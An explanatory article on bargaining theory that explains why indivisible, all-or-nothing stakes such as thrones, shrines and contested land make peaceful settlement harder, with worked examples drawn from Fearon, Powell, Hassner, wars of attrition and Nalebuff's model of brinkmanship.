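# Indivisible stakes in bargaining: why all-or-nothing disputes are harder to settle without conflict

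## Why rational parties should be able to avoid a costly fight

In bargaining theory, an indivisible stake is a disputed good that the parties can allocate in only a few ways, often only whole to one side or the other. A throne is the usual example, since only one monarch can hold it at a time. Holy sites and sole control of a territory also count in many disputes, because the parties refuse to split them even where a physical division is possible. Political scientists and economists study such stakes because indivisibility is one possible reason that people fight even when they can foresee the losses and could avoid them by settling.

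Even a party that expects to win a war can gain by settling first. Suppose two states fight over a province for a year, and at the end one of them holds two thirds of it. Had they agreed on that border at the start, each would have the same land and would also have kept its soldiers and money. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war. The political scientist James Fearon gave the puzzle its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he asked what stops two states from reaching a prewar agreement that avoids the costs they know they will pay. He thought that most familiar explanations fail to address this question. For instance, the lack of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose such a costly way to settle a dispute.

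### War as a costly lottery

The model has two parties, A and B, and a prize worth 1. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. War is a costly lottery in which A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A cA and costs B cB, both greater than zero and measured as shares of the prize.

To compare a gamble with a settlement, each party needs its expected value, which is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A gets 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and pays cA in either case. The same reasoning applies to B, so the two war payoffs are:

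- for A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA
- for B: 1 − p − cB

The least a party will accept in a settlement is its war payoff, because it can expect that much from fighting. A will therefore accept any x of at least p − cA. B will accept any settlement in which 1 − x is at least 1 − p − cB, which means x is at most p + cB. Both sides prefer any division between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. The width of this interval, called the bargaining range, is the combined cost of the fight, cA + cB, so a mutually acceptable deal exists as long as fighting is costly.

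Relative military strength shifts the range of settlements both sides would accept, but does not eliminate it. If A has an 80 percent chance of winning and each side's war costs equal 10 percent of the prize's value, both would accept any settlement that gives A between 70 and 90 percent. B would get only 10 to 30 percent, but it expects a net gain of just 10 percent from fighting. The two sides should therefore be able to agree on an unequal division without going to war.

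Fearon defines the cost terms relative to what the parties stand to gain. The same naval skirmish therefore has a higher cost when the prize is a rock that neither side much wants than when it is a capital city. This makes the bargaining range narrowest when the parties care most about the prize.

Powell applies the same logic to a slightly different version, in which fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize. The war payoffs are then p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d), and the range has width d.

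### Dividing $100

Fearon illustrates the result with two people who may keep $100 if they can agree on how to split it. Either can refuse to bargain and start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. The expected value of fighting is therefore 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 for each.

So neither will accept less than $30. Their war payoffs add up to $60, but they would have $100 to divide if they agreed, because fighting would destroy $40. In whole dollars, there are 39 splits that make both of them better off than fighting, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. In the notation above, p is 0.5, cA and cB are both 0.2, and the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

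Each person in this example expects to gain $30 from fighting, but neither has a reason to fight, because they could agree to any of 39 better deals instead. A common account of war holds that states fight when the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. Both people meet that condition, but it compares fighting with getting nothing rather than with the deals they could make.

A stake can be divisible even when the fight over it is winner-take-all. In the example, the winner of the fight takes the whole $100, but the two sides can divide the money instead, each taking $50 in place of an even chance of winning it all.

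### Lawsuits, strikes and inheritances

The same model describes a lawsuit if a trial replaces the war and legal fees replace the casualties. Daughety and Reinganum (2012) draw the same conclusion in *Settlement*, a survey of the economics of pretrial bargaining. They find that if the plaintiff and defendant agree on the likely award and the costs of a trial, they have no rational reason to hold one and can share the savings instead.

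Labour economists faced this puzzle when they tried to explain strikes. The economist John Kennan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007), argues that if a theory could predict when a strike will happen and how it will end, the employer and the union could use it to agree to that outcome in advance. For a long time, economists avoided this problem by treating strikes as mistakes. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020), in *Why Are There Strikes?*, trace that view to John Hicks, who attributed most strikes to "faulty negotiation".

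The same reasoning applies to inheritance disputes. Andreoni and Madoff (2007), in *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement*, built an experiment around a brother and sister whose mother moved $800,000 into the sister's account shortly before her death. The brother says the sister pressured their mother, and he claims the half he would have had under the will, $400,000. Going to court costs each of them $10,000. If both think they are equally likely to win, the brother expects to gain $190,000 from a trial and the sister expects to lose $210,000. Both would therefore expect to do better by settling for any payment from her to him between those two figures.

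### Deals the parties cannot find or cannot trust

People do sue, strike and go to war, so something must prevent them from settling. The literature has two standard explanations in which a bargaining range still exists.

One is private information, which is what one party knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. This would not do much harm if the parties could simply tell each other what they know. *Settlement and Trial* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014) therefore adds two conditions: the other side finds the information difficult or costly to verify, and the party that holds it has a reason to hide or misreport it. Suppose A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share of the same $100. A knows that fighting would cost B either $5 or $40, with equal probability, so B would expect either $45 or $10 from a fight. If A demands $55, B will accept in both cases.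 If A demands $90, B will accept only if its costs are high. Demanding $90 gives A an even chance of getting $90 or a fight worth $30, for an average of $60. This is more than $55, so a perfectly rational A demands $90 and accepts a 50% chance of a fight. Asking B about its costs would not help, because B would say $5 in either case.

Strikes can work the same way. Chun and colleagues explain that a firm knows its own profits and has good reason to understate them. A union can threaten a stoppage to find out how profitable the firm is, since a profitable firm loses more from one.

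The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit all sides but at least one would later gain by breaking it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they left each other alone than have a gunfight. Both would gain from a truce, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can believe the other will keep it.

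Shifts in power produce a less obvious case. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War*, a set of undergraduate lecture slides, works through a two-round version, which can be illustrated with dollar figures. Suppose there is $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year, and whoever wins a fight this year takes both. A fight costs each side $20. A has a 30 percent chance of winning now, but will have a 70 percent chance next year. If B fights now, it expects $70 + $70 − $20, or $120. The most A can offer B this year is the full $100. Next year A will be stronger and will need to leave B only $10, which is what B could then expect from fighting. B would therefore get $110 in total by accepting, which is less than it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

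If B took $65 each year, both sides would do better than by fighting now. B would get $130 in total and A would get $70, compared with the $120 and $40 they expect from a fight. But next year A would get only $35 by keeping the deal and could expect $50 from fighting, so it would break the deal. B can see that today, so the deal fails even though neither side is hiding anything or misjudging the other.

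The example counts next year's money at full value. Models of this kind generally multiply it by a discount factor δ, the weight a party puts on the next period compared with the present one. Powell shows that when the bargaining goes on indefinitely and δ is close to 1, B attacks if its expected loss of power, times 1 − d, is greater than d. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), B attacks when it expects its chance of winning to drop by more than 25 percentage points.

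There may be explanations other than these two. In *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, the economists Fernandez and Glazer found equilibria (sets of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own) in which a union strikes for several periods before it settles, even though both sides are rational and know everything relevant. Powell finds such explanations unconvincing when the same game also has peaceful equilibria that both sides prefer, unless someone can explain why the parties would end up in a wasteful one.

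### Three assumptions behind the range

Fearon's result that there is always some settlement both sides prefer to fighting depends on three assumptions: the parties know that there is a true probability that A would win, neither party is risk-acceptant, and the stake is continuously divisible.

The assumption about probability lets the parties hold different estimates, which can completely hide the range of settlements that both should prefer to a fight. If both people in the $100 example feel certain of victory, each expects $80 from a fight and will accept no less, so no split of $100 can satisfy both. Two fully rational people could not stay in that position for long, however. Daughety and Reinganum point out that both cannot win, so each should treat the other's confidence as evidence and revise their own estimate. They compare the situation to poker, where players who know the same deck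 can rationally disagree about the odds only because they hold different cards. On this view, a lasting disagreement about who would win comes from private information. Fearon partly explains the 1904 war between Russia and Japan this way. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about its own untested army and had better intelligence on Russian weaknesses, but it could not prove its case to the Russians without revealing how it meant to fight.

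Real bargainers are also overconfident, and a little overconfidence is enough to prevent a settlement. If the brother and sister each put their own chance in court at 60 percent, he will refuse anything under $230,000 and she will refuse to pay more than $170,000. Andreoni and Madoff suspect that overconfidence is why about 40 percent of disputed wills need a court to resolve them, compared with fewer than 8 percent of other civil suits, though the figure for wills comes from a single county's records. American judges must uphold or reject a contested gift outright, which makes overconfidence more expensive than if they could split the money. In their experiment, 5 of 20 pairs of students settled under the all-or-nothing rule and 10 of 20 settled when the judge had discretion. The samples are small, but the difference is in the direction they predicted.

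A risk-acceptant party prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff. It would turn down $50 for an even chance at $100, and may turn down every split that its opponent would accept. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception. Most people are risk-averse and would give something up to avoid the gamble. This widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to a fight, and two risk-averse parties would have such deals even if fighting cost them nothing.

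The remaining assumption is that the stake can be divided. In the model, the settlements acceptable to both parties lie between p − cA and p + cB, and if the stake is money, they can choose any point in that range. If the stake is indivisible, they may have only two possible settlements, each giving everything to one side, and both may fall outside the range. Fearon accepted this logic but doubted that many real disputes involve indivisible stakes, and Powell has argued that those that do should count as commitment problems.

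## What makes a stake indivisible

Almost anything can be physically divided. Young (1994), in *Dividing the Indivisible*, points out that a wall could split Jerusalem, and that countries could even split the atmosphere by sealing themselves inside huge plastic bubbles. Neither plan would give anyone what they wanted. Young concludes that when people call a good indivisible, they usually mean that dividing it would destroy much of its value.

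Whether a stake is indivisible depends on the outcomes the parties could agree on and what each outcome is worth to them. Suppose the whole good is worth 1 to A and 1 to B, and write each outcome as a pair of numbers with A's value first. If the stake is $100, the parties can choose (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.37, 0.63) or almost any other pair that adds up to 1. If the stake is indivisible, they can choose from only a few pairs with wide gaps between them, often just (1, 0) and (0, 1). They can still settle if both prefer one of these outcomes to a fight.

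### Four sources of indivisibility

| Why the list is short | Example | Outcomes (value to A, value to B) |
|---|---|---|
| The good has no parts | The South Pole | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
| Cutting destroys most of the value | A child, a painting | (1, 0), (0, 1) or (v, v), with v well below 0.5 |
| A rule allows only one holder | A throne | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
| The parties get little from a partial share | Land that both sides claim | (u(x), u(1 − x)) for any share x, with u convex |

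Goods with no parts are rare. The South Pole is an example because it is a single point and cannot be divided.

The classic example of a good that loses its value when cut is the baby in the biblical judgment of Solomon. Two women each claimed to be the mother, and the king proposed to cut the baby in half. According to Ben Ami Naama's review of *War on Sacred Grounds*, by the political scientist Ron Hassner, Hassner uses the story as his model of an indivisible good because half a baby is of no value to anyone (v = 0 in the table's notation).

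For other goods v may be higher, and the parties must compare the loss from dividing the good with the loss from fighting. If A and B are equally likely to win a fight, and fighting reduces each one's payoff by 0.1, each expects 0.4 from it. Both would therefore prefer a division that leaves each with 0.45, even though it wastes some of the good's value. If dividing the good would leave each with only 0.3, both would rather fight, so the good is effectively indivisible for bargaining purposes.

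An office or a legal status is indivisible because of a rule, such as the rule that a country has one monarch at a time. Political theorists have long made a similar claim about sovereignty, the supreme authority over a territory. *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty* quotes Le Bret, who wrote in 1632 that sovereignty is "no more divisible than a point in geometry". According to the essay, states have almost always divided this authority in practice. Jean Bodin, whose 1576 statement of the idea is the best-known early one, listed the powers of sovereignty, such as declaring war, collecting taxes and minting coins. Different people can hold these powers even if only one can hold the title. Thomas Hobbes rejected such a division because he thought it would dissolve the state. A dispute over an office is therefore hardest to settle when the parties care about the title itself or share Hobbes's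 view that the powers must stay together.

### All-or-nothing preferences and risk

Land that is easy to divide can still be an indivisible stake if a party gets little out of a partial share, even if half the land would sell for half the price of the whole. Economists represent such a party with a convex utility function, in which each extra piece adds more value than the one before. An example is u(x) = x², where x is the party's share of the land and u(x) is what that share is worth to it. Half the land is worth 0.5² = 0.25, a quarter as much as the whole, and the other half adds the remaining 0.75.

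A party with these preferences is also risk-acceptant. Suppose it can have half the land for certain or toss a coin for all of it. The half is worth 0.25 and the toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the party prefers the toss. It would give up the toss only for a guaranteed share of about 71 percent or more, because 0.71² is about 0.5. More generally, a chance p of getting everything is worth p, while a guaranteed share of p is worth only p².

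As the utility function becomes more convex, the land becomes more like an indivisible stake such as a throne. If u(x) = x⁵, half the land is worth about 0.03, and even 90 percent of it is worth only 0.59. At the extreme, a party gets no value from anything less than the whole.

One party who gets nothing from a partial share is enough to make disputed land indivisible. Suppose A is that party and B values every acre equally. Giving B any partial share that A held would make B better off and A no worse off, so the only outcomes worth considering are everything to A and everything to B.

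Fearon doubts that many leaders are risk-acceptant, but he also notes that the term's meaning depends on what the parties are measuring. Suppose a government wants a strip of land for a railway between two of its cities. Half the strip is useless to it, so it would prefer an even chance at the whole strip to a guaranteed half, even if it is very cautious with money. A party can therefore have all-or-nothing preferences about a particular good without liking risk in general, and such preferences may be more common than Fearon's comparison with compulsive gamblers suggests.

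### Hassner's three conditions

In 2003 Hassner proposed three conditions that make an issue indivisible. Kono (2017), in *Sacred Space Conflicts*, a critique of Hassner's work, reports them in roughly these terms:

- Integrity: the parties cannot subdivide the issue without reducing its value.
- Boundary: the parties are referring to the same thing.
- Nonfungibility: the parties cannot substitute the issue or exchange it for something of equal value.

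All three depend on what the parties believe. Hassner argues that whether a good can be physically divided matters less than whether the parties "perceive it as the kind of good that can be divided". Kono objects that any physical place is divisible, and that political negotiations should exclude some religious claims to the contrary. But a mediator who agreed with Kono would still have the same few acceptable outcomes to work with until the parties' beliefs changed.

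The boundary condition matters because two parties can use the same name for different things. If two groups both vow never to give up a holy city, but one means the temple quarter on the hill and the other means the town below it, each can have everything it wants.

Sosis, an anthropologist, argues in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that sacred land often has vague borders. During fieldwork in the Israeli town of Tzfat, residents told Sosis that the holy people buried there and in neighbouring Meron protected both places from attack. After a suicide bomber killed nine people on a bus at the Meron junction in 2002, the same residents explained that the junction lay outside Meron's historical borders. Sosis concludes that parties have more room to divide sacred land than a temple, where walls and gates mark exactly what is holy.

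Of the three conditions, nonfungibility matters most to whether compensation can settle a dispute. Two heirs may agree that they are fighting over a particular painting and that half of it would be nearly worthless, so the painting meets the other two conditions. But one heir can keep it and pay the other a sum worth t, which gives the outcome (1 − t, t). By adjusting t, they can reach any division, including (0.5, 0.5). If the good is nonfungible, no payment makes up for losing it. In the strictest case, the outcome is (1 − t, 0) however large t is, so the payer loses money and the other side is no more willing to settle.

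Hassner and Fearon differ mainly on whether every stake can be divided. Fearon argues that side payments (money or goods for the party that gives up the prize) should in principle make any issue perfectly divisible. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility*, a short teaching page, therefore treats indivisibility as an explanation for war in theory but not in practice. The side-payment argument is convincing for paintings and most land, but it fails when a party holds a sacred value, something it refuses to trade for any amount of material benefit.

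### High value, zero-sum conflict and stubbornness

A stake's value does not determine whether it can be divided. Two companies can split the revenue from an oil field worth billions down to the dollar, while two children may fight over a toy worth almost nothing. Hassner, quoted by Kono, points out that an indivisible good causes a dispute only when more than one party needs to own it.

Researchers have also distinguished tangible issues, which they expected to be easier to resolve, from intangible ones, which could persist through years of failed talks and repeated fighting. *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims* (2005) notes that many territorial claims involve both. One claim may cover farmland that a government would share and a historic site that it would not, so calling the whole territory indivisible can hide a possible deal over the farmland.

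In a zero-sum conflict, whatever one party gains the other loses, but the stake may still be easy to divide, as when two people split $100. A stake can also be indivisible in a conflict that is not zero-sum. Parents in a custody dispute cannot divide the child, but both are worse off if the child is unhappy.

Stubbornness is hard to tell apart from indivisibility, since a party can gain by pretending it has no use for a partial share. One test is whether it would accept half if the only alternative were nothing. A stubborn bargainer would, while a party with extreme all-or-nothing preferences would have no reason to want half. Public declarations are weak evidence either way. Sosis notes that successive Israeli governments from 1972 on declared Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel dismantled its settlements there in 2005.

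### Five test cases

The throne is indivisible because of a rule, which the parties could in principle change. Fearon discusses the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, in which rival candidates could have taken turns as king. He doubts that anyone suggested this, because it would have broken too many conventions to work inside Spain. A throne can still fail Hassner's nonfungibility condition, because a claimant who mainly wants income or rank may accept a pension or another title instead.

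Game Theory 101 also gives control of an island as an example of an indivisible issue, but a border can cross an island. The difficulty may be that one part is worth much more than the rest. Suppose a single harbour accounts for 80 percent of a small island's value. If the parties keep the harbour whole and treat the rest as one piece, A's share of the value can only be 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. Whether both sides would prefer one of these to fighting depends on their relative strength. Suppose fighting would do each side damage equal to 0.1 of the island's value. If they are equally strong, both prefer a settlement only when A's share is between 0.4 and 0.6, and none of the four possible shares is in that range. If A has an 80 percent chance of winning, the range is 0.7 to 0.9, so both would accept a deal in which A gets the harbour and B gets the rest.

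An indivisible good may provide something divisible. Parents cannot divide a child, for example, but they can divide the child's time. Young lists eight ways to allocate an indivisible good, including cutting it up, tossing a coin, taking turns and giving it to whoever has the strongest claim, and applies each to a painting and to a child. People usually choose a sale or compensation for works of art, and joint custody or sole custody by the fitter parent for children. Solomon's case was harder because the women disagreed about which of them was the mother, and joint custody would have given a child to an impostor for part of the time.

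A shrine can meet all three of Hassner's conditions. Hassner (2009), in *What Is Sacred Space*, explains that a shrine has clear boundaries because the religious community must define exactly where its rules on access and behaviour apply. Naama, citing the same book, reports that believers see any attempt to divide such a site as sacrilege. Whether the site can be replaced depends on its centrality, Hassner's term for how strongly a group believes that it offers contact with the divine, a divine presence and religious meaning. A congregation that loses a synagogue can build another. But some Jews believe that a divine presence remains in the Western Wall in Jerusalem, a surviving wall of the ancient Temple complex, and that God is therefore more likely to answer prayers there, so for them a new building elsewhere would not be a substitute.

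A veto right, the power to block a decision, can have two holders at once, unlike a throne. A dispute over a veto becomes all-or-nothing when party B wants to act without party A's consent and A wants to be able to stop B, because A can either block a given proposal or not. Even then, they can divide the subjects that the veto covers. For example, A might have the power to block treaties but not budgets.

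### Single goods and packages

Whether a stake is indivisible depends on both the good and the deals available to the parties. With one decision, party A either has a veto or does not. With ten equally important decisions, A can have a veto over any number of them from zero to ten, so the parties can adjust its share in steps of 10 percent. In general, two parties can allocate n indivisible goods in 2ⁿ ways.

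A package is even more useful if the parties value its contents differently. Suppose A and B both claim a shrine and an island. The shrine accounts for 70 percent of the package's value to A but only 30 percent to B, and the island accounts for the rest. If A takes the shrine and B takes the island, each gets 70 percent of what the package is worth to it, which is better than half of everything. Political scientists call this issue linkage, because it offsets a loss on one dispute with a gain on another.

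Sometimes the parties can create a second good. Young describes how United Nations negotiators did this in the 1970s, when developing countries feared that a few industrialised states would take the best sites for mining metals on the ocean floor. Seabed mining is profitable only on a large scale, so splitting up each site would have wasted much of its value. The negotiators instead required a company applying for a site to develop two, and let an international enterprise acting for developing countries choose one of them.

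Package deals do not help if both sides regard the shrine as irreplaceable. Adding islands, money or mining rights creates more possible settlements, but each one still leaves one side without the shrine.

Combining goods can also make a dispute harder to settle. Three disputed villages can be allocated between two governments in eight ways. If one government insists that the villages form a single homeland and that it must have all of them or none, only two of those allocations remain.

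## How an all-or-nothing stake can leave no acceptable settlement

If the whole prize has to go to one side, A's share can only be 0 or 1. A peaceful settlement is then possible only if one of those two numbers falls within the bargaining range, between p − cA and p + cB.

Suppose A gets everything. A has no objection, because it could not win more than the whole prize by fighting. B gets nothing, so it will agree only if it expects nothing or less from a fight. Its war payoff is 1 − p − cB, which is zero or less when cB is at least 1 − p. If B gets everything instead, A will agree only if p − cA is zero or less, which means that cA is at least p. So no peaceful allocation satisfies both sides exactly when

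cA < p and cB < 1 − p.

An all-or-nothing stake leaves no acceptable settlement when each side's chance of winning is greater than its cost of fighting, measured as a share of the prize. Each side then expects to gain from a fight, so neither will accept a settlement that gives it nothing.

### A $100 object

In the earlier example, two people can fight over $100 at a cost of $20 each. If they are instead disputing a single object worth $100 to either of them, each still expects $30 from a fight at even odds. Whoever gives up the object gets $0, so that person would rather fight. A peaceful handover would leave them with $100 in total, compared with $60 after a fight, but all $100 would go to the person who takes the object.

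Now suppose A has an 85 percent chance of winning. B would expect to lose $5 by fighting ($15 − $20), so B does better by letting A have the object. A then gets $100 instead of the $65 it could expect from fighting.

| A's chance of winning | A expects from a fight | B expects from a fight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$10 | $70 | A concedes |
| 30% | $10 | $50 | No settlement |
| 50% | $30 | $30 | No settlement |
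| 70% | $50 | $10 | No settlement |
| 85% | $65 | −$5 | B concedes |

With these costs, the two cannot settle if A's chance of winning is between 20 and 80 percent. Near either limit, a small change in strength can determine whether they fight. If A's chance is 79 percent, B expects to gain $1 by fighting, so it fights. If A's chance is 81 percent, B expects to lose $1 by fighting, so it gives up the whole stake. If they were bargaining over cash, the same change would only shift the range of acceptable splits by $2.

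Fearon writes that rational war over such an issue may take only "small costs for fighting and bad luck", where the luck concerns each side's odds of winning. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides omit the odds and give a simpler rule, that war results if an indivisible good is worth more than the bargaining range. In the example, the range is always $40 wide and the object is worth $100, so the rule predicts war, yet B concedes when A is strong enough. The rule is reliable only in the other direction. If a fight would cost the two sides at least as much in total as the prize is worth, at least one of them will prefer to concede.

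### Near equals and cheap fights

If fighting would cost each side a share c of the prize, the two sides have no acceptable settlement when A's chance of winning is between c and 1 − c. At a cost of 5 percent, they will fight if A's chance is between 5 and 95 percent. At a cost of 40 percent, they will fight only if it is between 40 and 60 percent. As the cost of fighting rises, settlement therefore becomes possible first between very unequal opponents and last between near equals.

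The two sides' costs of fighting are often unequal, in which case the range of odds that leaves no settlement is not centred on 50 percent. Suppose a fight would cost A 5 percent of the prize and B 40 percent. They have no settlement when A's chance of winning is between 5 and 60 percent. A will fight even with a 10 percent chance of winning, because that exceeds its 5 percent cost, while B will concede with a 35 percent chance because its cost is 40 percent. A side that can bear losses easily may therefore hold out against a much stronger opponent.

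The value of the prize also matters, because the model measures costs relative to it. If the object is worth $1,000 and a fight still costs each person $20, the cost falls from 20 percent of the prize to 2 percent. B's 15 percent chance of winning is worth $150, so B expects to gain $130 from fighting, whereas B would have avoided a fight over the $100 object. If the prize were divisible, some split would still be acceptable to both.

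### A stake that comes in a few parts

Many stakes are neither as rigid as a throne nor as flexible as cash. Suppose the parties are dividing n similar islands. A's share can be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, so neighbouring shares are 1/n apart. The bargaining range is cA + cB wide. If it is at least as wide as the gap between neighbouring shares, it cannot fit between them, so some division is sure to be acceptable once

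cA + cB ≥ 1/n.

This holds whatever the odds. If the range extends below 0 or above 1, one side expects to gain nothing from fighting and will let the other have all the islands.

A smaller number of parts may also be enough, depending on the odds. Suppose A has a 30 percent chance of winning (p = 0.3) and a fight would cost each side 0.1. Both will accept any share for A between 0.2 and 0.4. With two islands, A's share can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and none of these works. An even split would give B 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 it expects from a fight. With three islands, A can take one and B can take two. A then gets about 0.33, more than the 0.2 it expects from a fight, and B gets about 0.67, more than its 0.6. Three islands are enough at these odds, but the rule guarantees a settlement only when there are at least five.

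At even odds, the results for two and three islands are reversed. Both sides will accept any share between 0.4 and 0.6, so they can split two islands evenly, but with three islands one side would get at most a third and would rather fight. Dividing a stake into more parts can therefore eliminate an acceptable settlement.

On average, though, more parts help. In the $100 example, where fighting costs each side $20, a single object leaves no settlement when A's odds are between 20 and 80 percent, a span of 60 percentage points. With two objects worth $50 each, the parties fail to settle only when A's odds are between 20 and 30 percent or between 70 and 80 percent, a total of 20 points. With three equal objects, they can settle at any odds. In general, with n equal objects, the odds at which no settlement exists span 1 − n(cA + cB), or zero if that is negative.

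The example with two objects also limits the earlier point about near equals, because equal strength is most dangerous when the parties cannot split the stake evenly. Two evenly matched sides can take one object each. But a side with a 25 percent chance of winning would fight rather than accept nothing, and its opponent would fight rather than give up one of the objects.

When each side would lose little by fighting, the parts have to be very small. If a fight would make each side lose the equivalent of 1 percent of the prize, the parties need 50 equal parts to be sure of a settlement. If the parts are unequal, the widest gap between neighbouring shares matters more than the number of parts. On the island with the valuable harbour, A's share could be 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1, so the widest gap was 0.6. Dividing the poorer land into a hundred plots would not shrink that gap, because A would still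 have at most 0.2 without the harbour and at least 0.8 with it.

### Contests of endurance

In the fights considered so far, the amount of harm is fixed and the chance of victory is known. In many disputes, the harm to both sides instead grows until one of them gives up. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, credit the biologist John Maynard Smith with introducing the model in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. Economists have since used it to study strikes, price wars and competition between technical standards.

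Levin's lecture notes *Wars of Attrition* (2004) work through the simplest version. Two players want one object, each knows how much the other values it, and each pays a fixed amount per unit of time until one quits. Suppose the object is worth $100 to each player and holding out costs each $1 a day.

Neither player can plan to quit on a fixed date. If B were certain to quit on day 30, A would wait until then, so B would do better to quit at the start than to pay for 30 days and get nothing. If both players are going to fight, each has to be unpredictable and indifferent between quitting now and staying a little longer. Staying another day costs $1, so a player is indifferent when the other has a 1 percent chance of quitting that day, since 1 percent of the $100 prize is $1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player therefore quits at a rate of 1 percent a day. More generally, the rate is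 the daily cost divided by the value of the prize.

If two players each quit at a rate of 1 percent a day, the contest ends at a rate of 2 percent a day and lasts 50 days on average. Each player spends an average of $50, so together they spend $100, the whole value of the prize. Each has an even chance of winning the $100, which is worth $50 on average, so the expected gain is zero. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) extends this result to players with equal endurance whose payoffs change unpredictably during the contest, and finds that they also gain nothing on average.

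About one in seven contests goes past day 100, by which time each player has spent more than the object is worth. Continuing is still rational, because neither can recover the money already spent. Each player faces the same choice on day 101 as on day 1, which is whether to pay a dollar for a 1 percent chance of winning $100.

A more valuable prize does not leave the players better off. If the object is worth $200 and the daily cost stays at $1 each, each player quits at half the previous rate. On average, the contest then lasts 100 days and the players spend $200 between them.

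### Which side gives way

A war of attrition also has equilibria without any fighting. If A is certain that B will never quit, A's best choice is to quit at once, and B gets the object. B loses nothing by being ready to fight forever, because A quits before any fighting starts. The roles can also be reversed.

With even odds and fixed costs of $20, a player who conceded the object would give up an expected $30. In the symmetric war of attrition, by contrast, each player expects to gain nothing from fighting or conceding, so either could hand over the object without being worse off. A peaceful settlement therefore exists, but each player would prefer the other to concede.

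There are also many equilibria between immediate surrender and a full contest. Hendricks and colleagues show that one player may quit at the start with some probability. The players cannot both do this, because each would then gain by waiting an instant to see whether the other quit. Suppose A has a 40 percent chance of quitting immediately and the two otherwise fight as before. B then expects to gain $40, A expects to gain nothing, and the average waste falls from $100 to $60. The model alone does not determine which equilibrium will occur.

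Strangely, in the equilibrium where both players fight, the player who values the prize less is more likely to win. In an example from Levin, the object is worth 5 to player 1 and 10 to player 2, and each pays 1 per unit of time. Player 1 wins two thirds of the time because each player's rate of quitting has to keep the other indifferent between quitting and waiting. Player 2 has to quit fairly often to make waiting worthwhile for player 1, who has less to gain. Levin suggests that it may be more realistic for player 1 to drop out immediately.

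One way to get that result is to assume that each player has a small chance of being someone who will never quit. Levin's formula for this version gives a single equilibrium. If the chance is 1 percent for each player in the example, player 1 quits at the start with 90 percent probability. A player with less to gain has little reason to spend long finding out whether the opponent is bluffing. If the two players value the object equally, neither quits at the start and they fight.

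Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, takes this further by letting each player keep the value of the prize secret, so that the players know only how likely the other is to value it highly. As the chance of an opponent who cannot quit becomes extremely small, the player who seems less likely to value the prize very highly almost always gives up at once, even if that player values it more. Who gets the prize then depends on reputation, so each side has a reason to appear more determined than it is. If that chance is not quite so small, the weaker-looking player leaves quickly rather than instantly. Longer fights occur when the players look alike, just as evenly matched players have the most trouble avoiding a fight in the fixed-cost model.

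These predictions depend on assumptions about players who never quit. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, object that adding such players abandons the study of rational actors. In their model, two players with secret valuations compete for an indivisible object. Adding a small chance of a player who never quits leaves a single equilibrium if there is an upper limit on how much the object could be worth to either player, but many equilibria remain if there is no limit. Some commonly used distributions, including the exponential, have no upper limit, so a modeller's choice of distribution can determine whether the theory makes a clear prediction.

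### Brinkmanship

In a nuclear crisis, the main drawback of holding out is the growing risk of a disaster that neither side wants. The economist Thomas Schelling described brinkmanship as a "threat that leaves something to chance". Barry Nalebuff modeled the idea formally in 1986. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) describes and builds on his model.

Two parties move up a scale of escalation until one concedes or a disaster occurs at a level neither knows in advance. If the disaster comes first, both get a payoff of 0. If one party concedes first, it gets 1 and the other gets 1 + θ, where θ is the extra benefit of winning. Each party knows its own θ but not the other's. They cannot make offers or divide the benefit, so at every level each can only concede or continue.

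Nalebuff found that the expected damage does not depend on how quickly escalation becomes dangerous. When each step carries more risk, the parties take fewer steps before conceding, so the total risk they accept stays the same. Making each step safer therefore does not make the crisis safer overall, because the parties hold out longer.

The size of the stakes does matter. In the simplest case, both parties have the same θ and know it. Suppose winning would double a party's payoff (θ = 1). Holding out through a step with a 1 percent chance of disaster puts the safe payoff of 1 at risk, for an expected loss of 0.01. This is worthwhile only if the opponent has a 1 percent chance of conceding during the same step, since a concession would add 1 to the party's payoff. Both parties concede at this rate, so a concession is twice as likely as a disaster at every step, and the crisis ends peacefully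 two times out of three.

For other stakes, the chance of a peaceful end is 2/(2 + θ), which is 80 percent when θ is 0.5 and about 29 percent when θ is 5. Each party's average payoff is 1 whatever the stakes, the same as if it had conceded at the start. The risk of disaster cancels the whole benefit of winning, as the daily costs do in the war of attrition.

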